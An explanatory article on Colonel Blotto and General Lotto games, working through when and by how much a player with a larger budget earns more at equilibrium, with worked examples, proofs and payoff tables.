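# Does the Player with the Larger Budget Always Earn More in Colonel Blotto Games?

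## What is a Colonel Blotto game, and what does it mean to win on total payoff?

A Colonel Blotto game is a contest in which two players each divide a fixed budget over several battlefields, at the same time and without seeing the other's division. Whoever puts more on a battlefield wins it, and a player's payoff is the total value of the battlefields won. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921. Economists and political scientists have since used it to study presidential campaigns, research races in which a firm needs a whole set of patents, and the defence of computer systems. In all of these, one side often has more to spend. When the two players agree on what each battlefield is worth, the one with the larger budget never earns less at equilibrium. This can fail when they value the battlefields differently or when another assumption of the classical game does not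 hold.

### Twelve units against nine

A richer player with 12 units and a poorer player with 9 compete over three battlefields worth one point each. The budget ratio b, which is the poorer player's budget divided by the richer player's, is 0.75. If the richer player puts 4 units on each battlefield and the poorer player knows this, the poorer player can reply with 4.5, 4.5 and 0 and win two of the three. The same is true of any other fixed division the richer player chooses, because the two battlefields with the fewest units hold at most 8 in total, and 9 units are enough to beat both. If the richer player instead knows the poorer player's division, it can match that division on every battlefield, add one of its 3 remaining units to each, and win all three.

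So no pair of fixed divisions is stable. Against a known division, the richer player can always get 3 points and the poorer player at least 2, but there are only 3 points in total, so at least one of them would do better by switching. In their survey of such games, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) note the one exception, which is when the richer player can match the opponent's entire budget on every battlefield. Against 9 units on three battlefields, that takes 27 units. With fewer, the richer player can always lose at least one battlefield if the opponent knows the division.

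A player can avoid being predictable by dividing the budget at random. A probability distribution over ways of dividing the budget is called a mixed strategy. It must make the amount on each battlefield hard to guess while keeping the total equal to the budget. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, gives a method for three battlefields. The player draws an equilateral triangle with one side for each battlefield, inscribes a circle in it, and places a hemisphere on the circle. The player then picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface, with equal areas equally likely, and projects it straight down onto the triangle. The budget is divided in proportion to the projected point's distances from the three sides.

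Those three distances always add up to the height of the triangle, so the player spends the whole budget on every draw. And since slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, the amount on any one battlefield is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and two-thirds of the budget. For the richer player that means anywhere from 0 to 8 units. A poorer player who puts y units on a battlefield, with y no more than 8, now wins it with probability y/8. However the poorer player divides the 9 units, they win at most

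(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/8 ≤ 9/8

battlefields on average, where against a fixed division they won two for certain.

The poorer player has to randomise as well. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The question about budgets concerns play at equilibrium, where neither player leaves the other an opening to exploit.

### Values, ties and leftovers

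In the example, each battlefield is worth the same to both players. Game theorists call these common values. The battlefields may still differ from one another, so a game has common values if one battlefield is worth 5 to both players and two others are each worth 1 to both. With player-specific values, the same battlefield may be worth different amounts to the two players.

When both players place the same values on the battlefields, the game is constant-sum. The two payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever one player gains the other loses. When the players' values differ, the total can depend on who wins which battlefield. Suppose Red values three battlefields at 8, 1 and 1, and Blue values them at 1, 1 and 8. If Red wins the first two and Blue wins the third, Red earns 9 and Blue earns 8. If Blue wins the first two and Red wins the third, Red earns 1 and Blue earns 2. The players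 still compete for every battlefield, but they both prefer the first outcome.

In a constant-sum game, a player's payoff is the same at every equilibrium. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, an introduction to Blotto games for control engineers, Paarporn and Marden (2026) trace this property to John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The richer player therefore has a single equilibrium payoff, even when there are many equilibrium strategies. If the game is not constant-sum, the payoff may differ between equilibria, as Kovenock and Roberson (2015) showed in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* for games where each player has their own values for the battlefields.

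Unless stated otherwise, when the players put equal amounts on a battlefield, each wins it with probability one half. Other authors use different rules (Paarporn and Marden give every tie to one player), but for most budgets the choice makes no difference. If the n battlefields are equally valued, the tie rule needs care only when b is 2/n or less, where the wrong rule can leave the game without an exact equilibrium. A rule that gives a tied battlefield to neither player would be a bigger change, because the payoffs would no longer add up to a fixed total. The standard solutions rule this out by assumption, as *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) points out.

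The other convention is that unspent units are worth nothing, so players have no reason to hold any back and only their budgets limit their spending. Roberson and Kvasov (2012), in *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game*, call such resources "use it or lose it" and study what happens when players can keep what they do not spend.

### Colonel Blotto, General Lotto and the lottery

Three versions of the game come up often. In the Colonel Blotto game itself, the player who allocates more to a battlefield wins it, and every allocation across the battlefields must fit within the player's budget.

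The General Lotto game keeps the rule that the higher allocation wins, but players only have to meet their budgets on average. A player with 9 units may toss a coin and allocate 18 on heads and nothing on tails. This fits a politician making promises to a very large number of voters better than it fits an army, because the budget limits the average promise and some voters can get far more than others. The game appeals to theorists because they can work out the spending on each battlefield without making the individual draws fit together. In the Colonel Blotto game, the amounts drawn for the separate battlefields have to add up on every draw, so a large draw in one place forces smaller ones elsewhere.

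The Lottery Blotto game goes back to a strict budget, but a player now wins each battlefield with probability equal to their share of the spending there. If the richer player puts 4 units on each of three battlefields and the poorer player puts 3 on each, the poorer player wins each one with probability 3/7, or about 1.29 battlefields on average. Replying with 4.5, 4.5 and 0, which was so damaging before, now wins only about 1.06. One extra unit shifts the odds a little instead of deciding the battlefield, so a player loses much less by being predictable. In the standard lottery game, players do not need to randomise in equilibrium.

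### A short history

The name Colonel Blotto comes from a 1933 puzzle book by H. Phillips, according to Grometstein and Shoham's *Colonel Richard's Game* (1989). In the puzzle, the colonel has four units to send against three hostile units scattered over four mountain fortresses. Borel had introduced the game without that name twelve years earlier, but most cases were still unsolved in 1933. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (2021) reports that Borel and Jean Ville found the equilibria for three equal battlefields and equal budgets 17 years after Borel introduced the game. Gross and Wagner's 1950 memorandum solved the game on two battlefields for any pair of budgets, but its solution for three or more battlefields still required equal budgets. In 2006, the economist Brian Roberson worked out what each player earns with unequal budgets on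 three or more equally valued battlefields, the case that bears most directly on the advantage of a larger budget.

The General Lotto game developed alongside Colonel Blotto. The economist Roger Myerson used a version of it in 1993 to study how candidates court minorities. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, named the game and solved it for budgets in whole units. The 2015 paper by Kovenock and Roberson then covered General Lotto games with any budgets and any values, including values that differ between players, and extended part of the result to Colonel Blotto. Games with whole units are still hard to solve when the budgets differ. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, derived formulas for cases where the poorer player's budget is either fairly close to the richer player's or far below it. If the richer player has 30 units on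 three battlefields, the formulas apply when the poorer player has at most 10 or at least 18.

### Four things "winning" can mean

In the earlier example of 12 units against 9, suppose the richer player draws 6, 4 and 2 while the poorer player draws 0, 5 and 4. The poorer player wins two battlefields to one. This happens regularly when both players use random strategies, and it is not evidence against the advantage of a larger budget, because the total in a single play depends on luck as well as strength. A larger budget could conceivably guarantee a higher expected total payoff, which is the average over all the draws both players might make, and the question about the larger budget concerns this average.

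Winning more battlefields is different from earning a higher total payoff, unless all the battlefields are worth the same. If three battlefields are worth 5, 1 and 1 to both players, a player who wins the two small ones wins more battlefields but earns 2 points to the opponent's 5.

The remaining objective is to win a majority of the value. In an American presidential election, for example, a candidate who narrowly carries enough states gets the same prize as one who carries nearly all of them. With two players and common values, a player wins the majority in a single play exactly when that player has the higher total. Over many plays, however, the two objectives can favour different players. Suppose there are five equal battlefields, and one player wins three of them in 60 per cent of plays and none in the rest. That player wins the majority more often than the opponent, but has the lower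 average total, with 1.8 battlefields to the opponent's 3.2.

The two aims agree in one well-known case, Borel's original game with three equal battlefields and equal budgets. Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, observed that maximising the number of battlefields captured is then essentially the same as maximising the chance of capturing most of them. Neither side can outspend the other everywhere, so, ties aside, each captures one or two battlefields, and the expected number is one plus the chance of a majority. This no longer holds when budgets are unequal, because a player with 12 units can beat one with 9 on all three battlefields, and the third win adds to the total without affecting the majority.

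Majority games are also much harder to solve, and some have no equilibrium. Young considered two lobbyists with equal budgets buying the votes of three legislators, where a bill passes only with the votes of the first legislator and at least one of the others. Both lobbyists want to spend nearly all of their budgets on the first legislator, but not quite all. This game has no equilibrium even in mixed strategies, so we can't compare the players' equilibrium payoffs.

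Changing the objective can also reverse the advantage of a larger budget. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who must hold every one of several targets against an attacker who needs to breach only one. With three targets and General Lotto budgets, a defender with twice the attacker's resources keeps them all safe only a third of the time. But that defender gets nothing for holding two targets out of three, so the result doesn't show what a larger budget earns when every battlefield won adds its value to the total.

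Raw point totals are comparable when the players share the same values. When they do not, the totals are on separate scales, and doubling all of Red's values would double Red's score without changing anything Red does. The usual remedy is to express each player's total payoff as a share of everything that player could have won. In the outcome that suits them both, Red gets 0.9 and Blue gets 0.8. With common values, the two shares add up to one, so the player with more than half is ahead. With player-specific values, both players can get more than half, and the richer one can do so and still be behind.

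## Why can the richer player never fall behind when both value the battlefields alike?

With common values, a player whose budget is at least as large as its opponent's gets at least half of the total value at equilibrium, and more than half if its budget is larger. The proof does not require knowing the equilibrium strategies, which is useful because for many combinations of budgets and values, nobody has a formula for them.

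### Copying the poorer player

In any equilibrium of the game with 12 units against 9, the richer player could switch to the poorer player's strategy, because any division that fits within 9 units also fits within 12. It would copy the probabilities the poorer player uses to choose a division, not the particular division chosen, so the two players would draw their divisions independently from the same distribution.

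If the richer player copies the poorer player's mixed strategy, their amounts on any one battlefield are independent draws from the same distribution. Each player is therefore equally likely to have the larger amount, and a tie gives each an even chance, so the richer player wins the battlefield with probability one half, whatever the distribution. A player's amounts on different battlefields depend on each other because they must fit within the budget, but the expected total is still the sum of the expected payoffs on each battlefield. The richer player's expected payoff from copying is therefore exactly half of the total value.

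At equilibrium, neither player can earn more by switching strategies, so the richer player must already earn at least half the total value, which leaves at most half for the poorer player.

At equilibrium, the richer player earns at least as much as it would from any other strategy available to it. That includes copying the poorer player's strategy, even though the richer player doesn't normally do so.

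### Spending the difference

The copy leaves 3 of the 12 units unspent. Suppose the richer player adds one of them to each battlefield, so that it now has X + 1 against Y. If X was short of Y by less than one unit, a loss becomes a win. If X and Y were equal, a tie becomes a win. No result gets worse. Since X falls just short of Y as often as Y falls just short of X, the chance of winning the battlefield rises by at least

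½ · P(|X − Y| < 1),

which is half the probability that the two draws land within one unit of each other.

That probability can't be zero, however the poorer player randomises. We can divide the range from 0 to 9 into ten intervals, the first running from 0 up to but not including 1, and so on. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the probabilities that a draw lands in each interval, two independent draws land in the same one with probability p₁² + … + p₁₀². This sum is at least 1/10 because the ten probabilities add up to one. So the richer player's chance of winning each battlefield rises by at least 1/20, and its total payoff is at least 0.55.

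The same steps work for n battlefields and any budget ratio b below one. The richer player's share is at least

1/2 + 1/(2k),

where k is nb/(1 − b) rounded down, plus one. This is the number of intervals it takes to cover the poorer player's budget when each is as long as the spare amount per battlefield. With 12 units against 11 on three battlefields, k is 34 and the bound is about 0.515. The battlefields need not be equally valuable, because the chance of winning goes up by at least 1/(2k) on each one.

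The bound is crude. In *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) give the richer player's exact share as 0.625 when the budgets are 12 and 9 units.

### Two units against one

The smallest interesting case has two battlefields worth one point each, a richer player with 2 units, and a poorer player with 1. Suppose the poorer player tosses a fair coin to choose a battlefield and puts its whole unit there. The table gives the richer player's points for several of its possible allocations.

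| Richer player's division | Against (1, 0) | Against (0, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.5), a copy plus half a unit on each | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Copying the poorer player's strategy earns the richer player half of the two points, as expected, and the spare unit adds another half point, for a total of 1.5. No other division does better. The richer player averages exactly 1.5 whenever they spend everything and put something on both battlefields.

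Suppose the richer player puts one unit on each battlefield. The poorer player can earn half a point by putting its whole unit on one battlefield and tying there, while any other division earns nothing. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. The richer player gets 3/4 of the total and the poorer player gets 1/4.

The result is the same if the players can only use whole units. Dziubiński scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1 and averages over the battlefields. On that scale, the richer player's equilibrium payoff is one minus the budget ratio. When the ratio is 1/2, the payoff is also 1/2, which again means winning three-quarters of the value.

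### Raising a player's own budget

The copying argument compares the two players. In a constant-sum game, a player also can't do worse after its own budget grows.

The question only makes sense if each pair of budgets has a single equilibrium payoff, and Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu (2017) include a short proof of this in *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game*. Suppose there are two equilibria, E and F, and the richer player uses its strategy from E against the poorer player's strategy from F. The richer player has departed from F, so it earns no more than its payoff in F. The poorer player has departed from E, so it earns no more than its payoff in E. Their earnings always add up to one, so the richer player's payoff in F plus the poorer player's payoff in E is at least one. The richer player therefore earns at least as much in F as in E. Exchanging the roles of E and F gives the reverse, so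 the two payoffs are equal.

In *Zero Sum Games*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) ask students to show that forbidding one of a player's actions never raises that player's equilibrium payoff. The budget question is a special case. In a constant-sum game, the equilibrium payoff is the most a player can guarantee, which is the best worst case among its strategies. A player with 12 units can still use every strategy it had with 11. The worst case of each is the same because the opponent's options haven't changed, so the best worst case can't fall.

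With equal budgets, the players are in identical positions, so each earns half. Raising one player's budget can't push that player below half, but it may not increase the payoff either. A player with 30 units against 9 on three equal battlefields can put 10 on each and win everything, so a 31st unit adds nothing.

Osborne and Rubinstein also ask for examples of other games in which a new option hurts the player who gets it. Suppose Red has only one action. If Blue plays left, Red gets 3 and Blue gets 2, and if Blue plays right, each gets 1, so Blue plays left. Now suppose Red gains a second action that pays Red 4 and Blue 0 against left, and Red 2 and Blue 1 against right. The new action is better for Red whatever Blue does, so Red will use it. Blue therefore switches to right, and Red gets 2 instead of 3.

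### Where each assumption enters

The guarantee depends on six assumptions: two players, common values, units that are equally effective for both players, split ties, resources with no other use, and equal information. In some games that drop one of these assumptions, the poorer player earns more than the richer one.

The richer player can copy the poorer player's strategy because both have the same information. If only the poorer player has seen which battlefield is valuable today, its strategy may be to put most of its budget there, and the richer player can't copy that. The richer player can still get at least half of the total expected value without copying if its budget advantage is large enough. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) shows that, with n battlefields, it is enough for the ratio of the poorer player's budget to the richer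 player's to be below 2/n if n is even, or below 2/(n + 1) if n is odd. The richer player can then put more than the opponent's whole budget on each of the battlefields with the highest expected values, which together hold at least half of the total. With two battlefields, any budget advantage is enough.

The copy earns half only if a unit counts the same for both players. If each of the poorer player's units were worth 1.5 of the richer player's, 9 of them would match 13.5 of the richer player's, and a copy would lose more often than it won.

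The rule that ties are split matters because the players can tie when the richer one copies the poorer one's strategy. In the equilibrium that Bichler and Ghosh describe for 12 units against 9, the poorer player leaves each battlefield empty a quarter of the time, so that player and an exact copy would both leave it empty one time in sixteen. If the poorer player won every tie, the copy would earn less than half. The richer player can prevent this by adding a tiny amount to every battlefield, which turns each tie into a win. The guarantee therefore holds under any tie rule, as long as the richer player has a strictly larger budget and can divide it finely.

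*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* notes that some laboratory experiments award a tied battlefield to nobody. The argument still holds under that rule, because the richer player gets at least half and the payoffs add up to at most one. But if budgets come in whole units and the richer player has fewer spare units than there are battlefields, that player may be unable to break every tie, and the argument fails.

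The remaining assumptions make the payoffs add up to a fixed total, so a minimum payoff for the richer player also sets a maximum for the poorer one. With a third player, the richest can copy the second richest, and those two then earn the same. But the copying may have lowered the second richest player's payoff, so we can't infer what that player earned before.

If unspent units keep some value, as in the version that Roberson and Kvasov study, the total also depends on how much the players hold back. Spending the spare units then means losing the value they would have kept, which the strict version of the argument leaves out.

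### When the players' values differ

The argument needs common values only for the step about the poorer player's payoff. If the richer player copies the poorer player's strategy, it wins each battlefield with probability one half, however either player values it. So even with player-specific values, the richer player gets at least half of its own total value, and its spare budget raises that strictly above half. Kovenock and Roberson found equilibria with differing payoffs in such games, and this lower bound holds at all of them.

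The richer player doesn't need to know the poorer player's values. It can play an equilibrium strategy of the game in which both players have the richer player's values. That game is constant-sum, so the strategy guarantees the richer player at least its equilibrium payoff from that game, whatever the actual opponent does.

When the players value the battlefields differently, the poorer player can earn a larger share of its total than the richer player does. Suppose Red is richer and values two battlefields at 5 each, while Blue values them at 9 and 1. If Blue wins the first and Red wins the second, Blue gets 90 per cent of its total and Red gets exactly half of its own. This is consistent with Red's guaranteed minimum of half, because Red loses only 5 points when Blue gains 9. Outcomes like this occur at equilibrium in some games, depending on the budgets and values. The argument guarantees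 no minimum for the poorer player, because the richer player's strategy may exceed the poorer player's budget.

### Does the game have a value?

The argument so far assumes an equilibrium, so it doesn't cover games without one. Copying gives the richer player a good reply to every strategy the poorer player might use. But the reply depends on that strategy, and because the players choose at the same time, the richer player can't see the poorer player's strategy before choosing its own.

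The first amount to compare is the most the richer player can guarantee without knowing the poorer player's strategy. The second is the lowest payoff the poorer player can hold the richer player to when the richer player knows that strategy and replies as well as possible. The second is never smaller than the first, and if they are equal, the common amount is called the value of the game. Copying the poorer player's strategy shows directly that the second amount is at least half, but the same follows for the first only if the game has a value.

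With whole units, the players have finitely many ways to divide their budgets, so von Neumann's theorem ensures that the game has a value. With divisible budgets there are infinitely many ways, and payoffs jump at ties, where a tiny extra amount wins a player the whole battlefield instead of half.

Solving the game with smaller and smaller units doesn't always get around this. For two equal battlefields and a budget ratio of 2/3, Bichler and Ghosh construct exact equilibria of the whole-unit game for arbitrarily small units. In each of them, the poorer player could gain 1/12 of the total value by using an amount that falls between two units.

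Two other papers, including *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020), relied on general theorems about games with discontinuous payoffs. According to Bichler and Ghosh, the conditions of those theorems can fail when budgets are unequal and players split ties. Bichler and Ghosh's counterexample has two equal battlefields and a budget ratio of 1/3, such as 3 units against 1.

Suppose the richer player puts 1 unit on the first battlefield and 2 on the second, and the poorer player puts its single unit on the first. They tie on the first battlefield and the richer player wins the second, so the shares are 3/4 and 1/4. If the richer player moves any small amount from the second battlefield to the first, it wins both, and its share jumps to 1. One of the theorems requires, roughly, that near any point like this that is not an equilibrium, some player can secure strictly more than the share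 it gets as the amount moved shrinks to zero. Neither player can do that here. The richer player's share is already 1. The poorer player would have to secure more than zero against every nearby division, but some of those divisions put more than one unit on each battlefield, so it would lose both however it placed its unit.

The game in this example has a simple equilibrium, in which the richer player puts 1.5 units on each battlefield and wins both. The example shows only that the theorems can't be used to prove that an equilibrium exists.

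Bichler and Ghosh instead prove directly that every game with common values, at least two battlefields and unequal budgets has a value. They start by adding small random changes to the richer player's strategy. They shift each positive allocation by a small random amount and put a tiny random amount on each battlefield the player would have left empty. The changes sum to zero, so the player still spends exactly its budget.

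If the original amounts were tied above zero, the blurred strategy wins with probability close to one half, which is worth about the same as splitting the tie. If both players had left the battlefield empty, the blurred strategy wins it. Everywhere else, a small enough blur doesn't change who wins. The richer player therefore loses nothing, in the limit, by using only blurred strategies. The proof uses the larger budget only when the richer player puts everything on a single battlefield, because that player must be able to take a little away and still beat whatever the opponent sends there.

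Against a blurred strategy, exact ties have probability zero, so the payoff changes continuously as the poorer player changes how it divides its budget. The Kneser–Fan theorem, a relative of von Neumann's result, therefore applies, since it requires this kind of continuity for only one of the two players. Gross and Wagner had already constructed equilibria for equal budgets in 1950, so that case doesn't need the new proof.

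Whatever strategy the poorer player chooses, the richer player can copy it, spread the spare budget, and earn at least 1/2 + 1/(2k), where k depends only on the budgets and the number of battlefields. Because this minimum margin is the same for every strategy the poorer player might choose, the game's value is above one half whenever the budgets differ. If the margin could shrink towards zero, the value might still be exactly one half. The existence of a value doesn't by itself guarantee an exact equilibrium, since the richer player may only be able to get as close to the value as it likes, but that is enough to guarantee it more than half.

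## How much more does the larger budget earn when all battlefields are worth the same?

In the General Lotto game, players only have to stay within their budgets on average. If b is the poorer player's budget divided by the richer player's, the richer player earns 1 − b/2 of the total value and the poorer player earns b/2. The gap is 1 − b, which is also the fraction by which the poorer player's budget falls short of the richer player's. With budgets of 12 and 9 units, the richer player earns 0.625 of the total and the poorer player earns 0.375, a gap of a quarter.

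So the payoffs are more unequal than the budgets. Budgets in the ratio 4 to 3 produce payoffs in the ratio 5 to 3, and a player with twice the opponent's budget earns three times as much. In the Lottery Blotto game, by contrast, a player with 9 units against 12 would get 3/7 of the total.

The same payoffs hold in the Colonel Blotto game if there are at least three equal battlefields and the budgets are not too far apart. Otherwise the strict budget can reduce the poorer player's share, sometimes to zero.

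### Solving the General Lotto game

Let R be the richer player's budget, P the poorer player's, and n the number of equal battlefields. Players only have to stay within their budgets on average, so a player can replace any amount with a lottery that has the same mean and gives either a smaller or a larger amount. This is worthwhile unless the chance of winning rises in a straight line with spending. If some amounts gave a better return than others, the player would use only those, and the opponent could exploit the amounts the player never spends.

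A player who puts x units on a battlefield wins it with the probability that the opponent has put in less than x. If that probability rises in a straight line with x, the opponent's amount is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, except that it may be exactly zero with some extra probability. Both players have the same maximum, T, because neither needs to put in more than the other's largest amount. They can't both leave a battlefield empty with positive probability, since either could then win the ties by adding almost nothing.

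So one player's amount is uniform between 0 and T, with an average of T/2. The other player must be the poorer one, because it sometimes leaves the battlefield empty and therefore spends less on average. The richer player's average is R/n, so T is 2R/n. To average P/n, the poorer player must compete with probability P/R, which is b.

At equilibrium, the richer player draws its allocation to each battlefield uniformly between 0 and 2R/n. The poorer player leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1 − b and otherwise draws from the same distribution. When the poorer player competes for a battlefield, each side is equally likely to win, so the poorer player wins each battlefield with probability b/2. Kovenock and Roberson proved that these are the only possible equilibrium distributions on individual battlefields.

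### Why neither player can do better

Against the richer player's strategy, y units win a battlefield with probability y/T if y is at most T. Larger amounts win for certain, but they cost more than they add. However the poorer player randomises, the expected number of battlefields won is therefore at most

P/T = nP/(2R) = nb/2,

which is a share of b/2. The poorer player already gets that.

Against the poorer player's strategy, any positive amount x up to T wins with probability (1 − b) + bx/T. The richer player spends R on average across the n battlefields, so it wins at most

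n(1 − b) + bR/T = n(1 − b/2)

battlefields, which is again what it gets at equilibrium.

In the limit, an extra unit of budget is worth 1/(2R) of the total value to the poorer player, or about 4.2 per cent when the richer player has 12 units. It is worth b/(2R) to the richer player, or about 3.1 per cent when the poorer player has 9 units. An extra unit is always worth more to the poorer player, by a factor of 1/b.

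Paarporn and Marden point out that General Lotto payoffs depend only on the budget ratio and the total value at stake, so the number of battlefields and their relative values don't matter.

### Budgets that must hold every time

Both limits still apply in the Colonel Blotto game, because a player who never exceeds the budget also stays within it on average. So if each player can draw amounts that always add up to its budget and follow its General Lotto distribution on every battlefield, the two strategies are an equilibrium with the same payoffs as in General Lotto.

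Gross and Wagner had already found a suitable strategy for the richer player in 1950. Their hemisphere method works on a regular polygon with one side for each battlefield, just as it does on the triangle, so each amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2R/n and the amounts always add up to R. They devised the method for equal budgets, but the richer player can use it unchanged against a smaller budget.

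The poorer player has the harder problem, because they must leave some battlefields empty and spend exactly P units on the rest. Amounts in the General Lotto equilibrium go up to 2R/n, and the poorer player can put that much on a battlefield only if P is at least 2R/n, which means b is at least 2/n.

When b is exactly 2/n, the poorer player has a simple equilibrium strategy. With 8 units against 12 on three battlefields, the poorer player picks two battlefields at random and splits the 8 units between them at a random point. Each battlefield is then empty a third of the time and otherwise gets an amount uniform between 0 and 8, as the equilibrium requires. The strategies are more complicated for larger budget ratios, but Roberson (2006) constructed them for every b between 2/n and 1, so the poorer player's share is b/2 throughout that range.

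In the 2017 paper by Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu, the "asymmetric" game of the title is one in which a player's allocations cannot decrease from one battlefield to the next, rather than one with unequal budgets of this kind.

### Why a strict budget hurts the poorer player

Now suppose the poorer player has 6 units against 12 on three battlefields. In the General Lotto equilibrium, the poorer player sometimes puts as many as 8 units on a battlefield, which is more than its whole budget. It can do this in General Lotto by spending less on another occasion, but not in Colonel Blotto, where the richer player knows that the poorer player will never put more than 6 units on any battlefield.

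The richer player can take advantage of this by putting 6 units on one random battlefield and splitting the other 6 at a random point between the remaining two. It is certain to win the first battlefield if it wins a tie at 6 or adds a tiny amount to avoid one. The poorer player still picks two battlefields at random and splits its budget between them.

Against this strategy, each unit the poorer player spends adds 1/9 to its chance of winning a battlefield. With 6 units, it therefore wins 2/3 of a battlefield on average, or 2/9 of the total value. In the General Lotto game, the poorer player would earn 1/4.

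Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a short correction to the 2006 solution, gives the general result for b between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. The richer player puts exactly P on a battlefield with probability 2/(nb) − 1 and otherwise draws an amount uniformly between 0 and P. The poorer player's share is

2/n − 2/(n²b).

At b = 2/n this equals b/2, so the payoff doesn't jump where the two ranges meet. The correction also withdraws the claim that the richer player's distributions are unique in this range, though the payoffs are still unique.

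According to Kovenock and Roberson, the poorer player competes on fewer battlefields at a time as its budget shrinks, choosing them at random, so that the amounts it places there remain large enough to win. When b reaches 2/n, it is competing on only two. Below 2/n, it can't concentrate its budget any further in this way, so its payoff falls below the General Lotto payoff.

If b is below 1/n, the richer player can put more than P on every battlefield and win them all, so the poorer player gets nothing. In the General Lotto game, the poorer player would still get b/2, however small its budget.

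### Two battlefields and payoffs that move in steps

With only two battlefields, whatever a player doesn't put on one goes to the other. Suppose the budgets are again 12 and 9. If the richer player puts x on the first battlefield and the poorer player puts y there, they put 12 − x and 9 − y on the second. The richer player wins both battlefields if y is less than x but greater than x − 3. Otherwise, leaving ties aside, each player wins one, because the poorer player can never win both.

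The richer player wins both battlefields only if y falls strictly inside a window 3 units wide, the size of its spare budget. The poorer player can choose y to be 0, 3, 6 or 9 with equal probability. Any window of that width contains at most one of these numbers strictly inside it, so the richer player wins both battlefields at most a quarter of the time.

The richer player can achieve that quarter by choosing 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 or 10.5 with equal probability. The four windows cover 0 to 9 end to end, so every y falls in one of them. If y is on the border between two windows, the resulting ties give the same average. The richer player therefore wins 1.25 battlefields on average, a share of 0.625.

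The result depends only on how many positions the poorer player can fit between 0 and P while keeping them at least R − P apart. That number, m, is 1/(1 − b) rounded down. Gross and Wagner showed that the richer player's lead is 1/m of the total when the two battlefields are equally valuable, so the poorer player's share is

1/2 − 1/(2m).

This gives the poorer player 1/4 when b is at least 1/2 but below 2/3, 1/3 when b is at least 2/3 but below 3/4, and 3/8 when b is at least 3/4 but below 4/5. When b is below 1/2, there is only one position and the poorer player gets nothing. Dziubiński credits Macdonell and Mastronardi with describing all the equilibria of the two-battlefield game in 2015.

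Extra budget earns nothing within a step. Against an opponent with 12 units, a player with either 8 or 8.9 units gets 1/3 of the total. The share rises to 3/8 at 9 units and stays there until the player has 9.6, when a fifth position fits.

The richer player may also gain nothing from a larger budget over a wide range. Against 9 units, a player with 14 gets 3/4 of the total, and so does a player with 18. A player with more than 18 units wins both battlefields and gets the remaining quarter too.

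At the lower end of each step, the poorer player's share is b/2, as in the General Lotto game. It then stays below b/2 until the next step begins.

### Steps with more battlefields

Steps also appear with three or more battlefields when b is between 1/n and 1/(n − 1). The richer player can then match the poorer player's whole budget on all but one battlefield and have e = R − (n − 1)P left over. Roberson and Kvasov point out that in this range the richer player can't leave any battlefield empty without putting more than P somewhere else, where the excess is wasted.

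The players are back to something like the game on two battlefields. The richer player chooses two battlefields at random, puts P on each of the others, and divides the remaining P + e between the chosen pair. The poorer player also chooses two battlefields at random and splits its budget between them using evenly spaced amounts. The richer player's spare budget on its chosen pair is e, so what matters is again how many positions the poorer player can use. The poorer player's share works out as

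(2/n²) · (1 − 1/m),

where m is now P/e rounded up. Ties can matter at the exact ends of the steps.

If the poorer player has 5 units and the richer has 12 on three battlefields, then e is 2 and m is 3, so the poorer player gets 4/27, or about 0.148. The General Lotto payoff would be 0.208. Against 12 units, the poorer player gets the same 4/27 with any budget above 4.8 and up to about 5.14. There are infinitely many such steps, and they become shorter as b approaches 1/(n − 1).

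The table gives the poorer player's share of the total value for several budget ratios. The richer player gets the rest.

| Budget ratio b | Two battlefields | Three battlefields | Ten battlefields | General Lotto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.70 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
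| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.075 |

More battlefields usually help the poorer player, but not always. With half the richer player's budget, it earns more on two battlefields than on three. With ten battlefields, the strict budget affects payoffs only when the poorer player has less than a fifth of the richer player's budget. The Blotto payoff converges to the General Lotto payoff as the number of battlefields grows, and Paarporn and Marden consider the General Lotto payoff an accurate approximation from about ten battlefields.

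### Whole units

If players can't divide their units, beating an opponent on a battlefield takes at least one extra unit rather than a tiny amount more, and this can help the poorer player.

Suppose the richer player has 15 units and the poorer player has 8, on three equal battlefields. The richer player can choose only odd amounts, so that each battlefield is equally likely to get 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 units. The poorer player picks two battlefields at random and splits the 8 units between them in even amounts, with each split equally likely. An even amount y beats the richer player's amount with probability y/10, so 8 units win 0.8 of a battlefield on average, which is 4/15 of the total, or about 0.267. With divisible units, the poorer player would get only 0.25, because the richer player could guarantee winning a battlefield with barely more than 8 units, instead of the 9 it needs here.

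Dziubiński shows that this is an instance of a general result. The poorer player's share is exactly b/2 if three conditions hold:

- The richer player's budget is a multiple of the number of battlefields.
- The richer player's budget and the number of battlefields are both odd or both even.
- The poorer player has at least 2R/n − 2 units.

The second condition is there because the richer player's strategy uses only odd amounts. Three odd numbers can't add up to an even budget.

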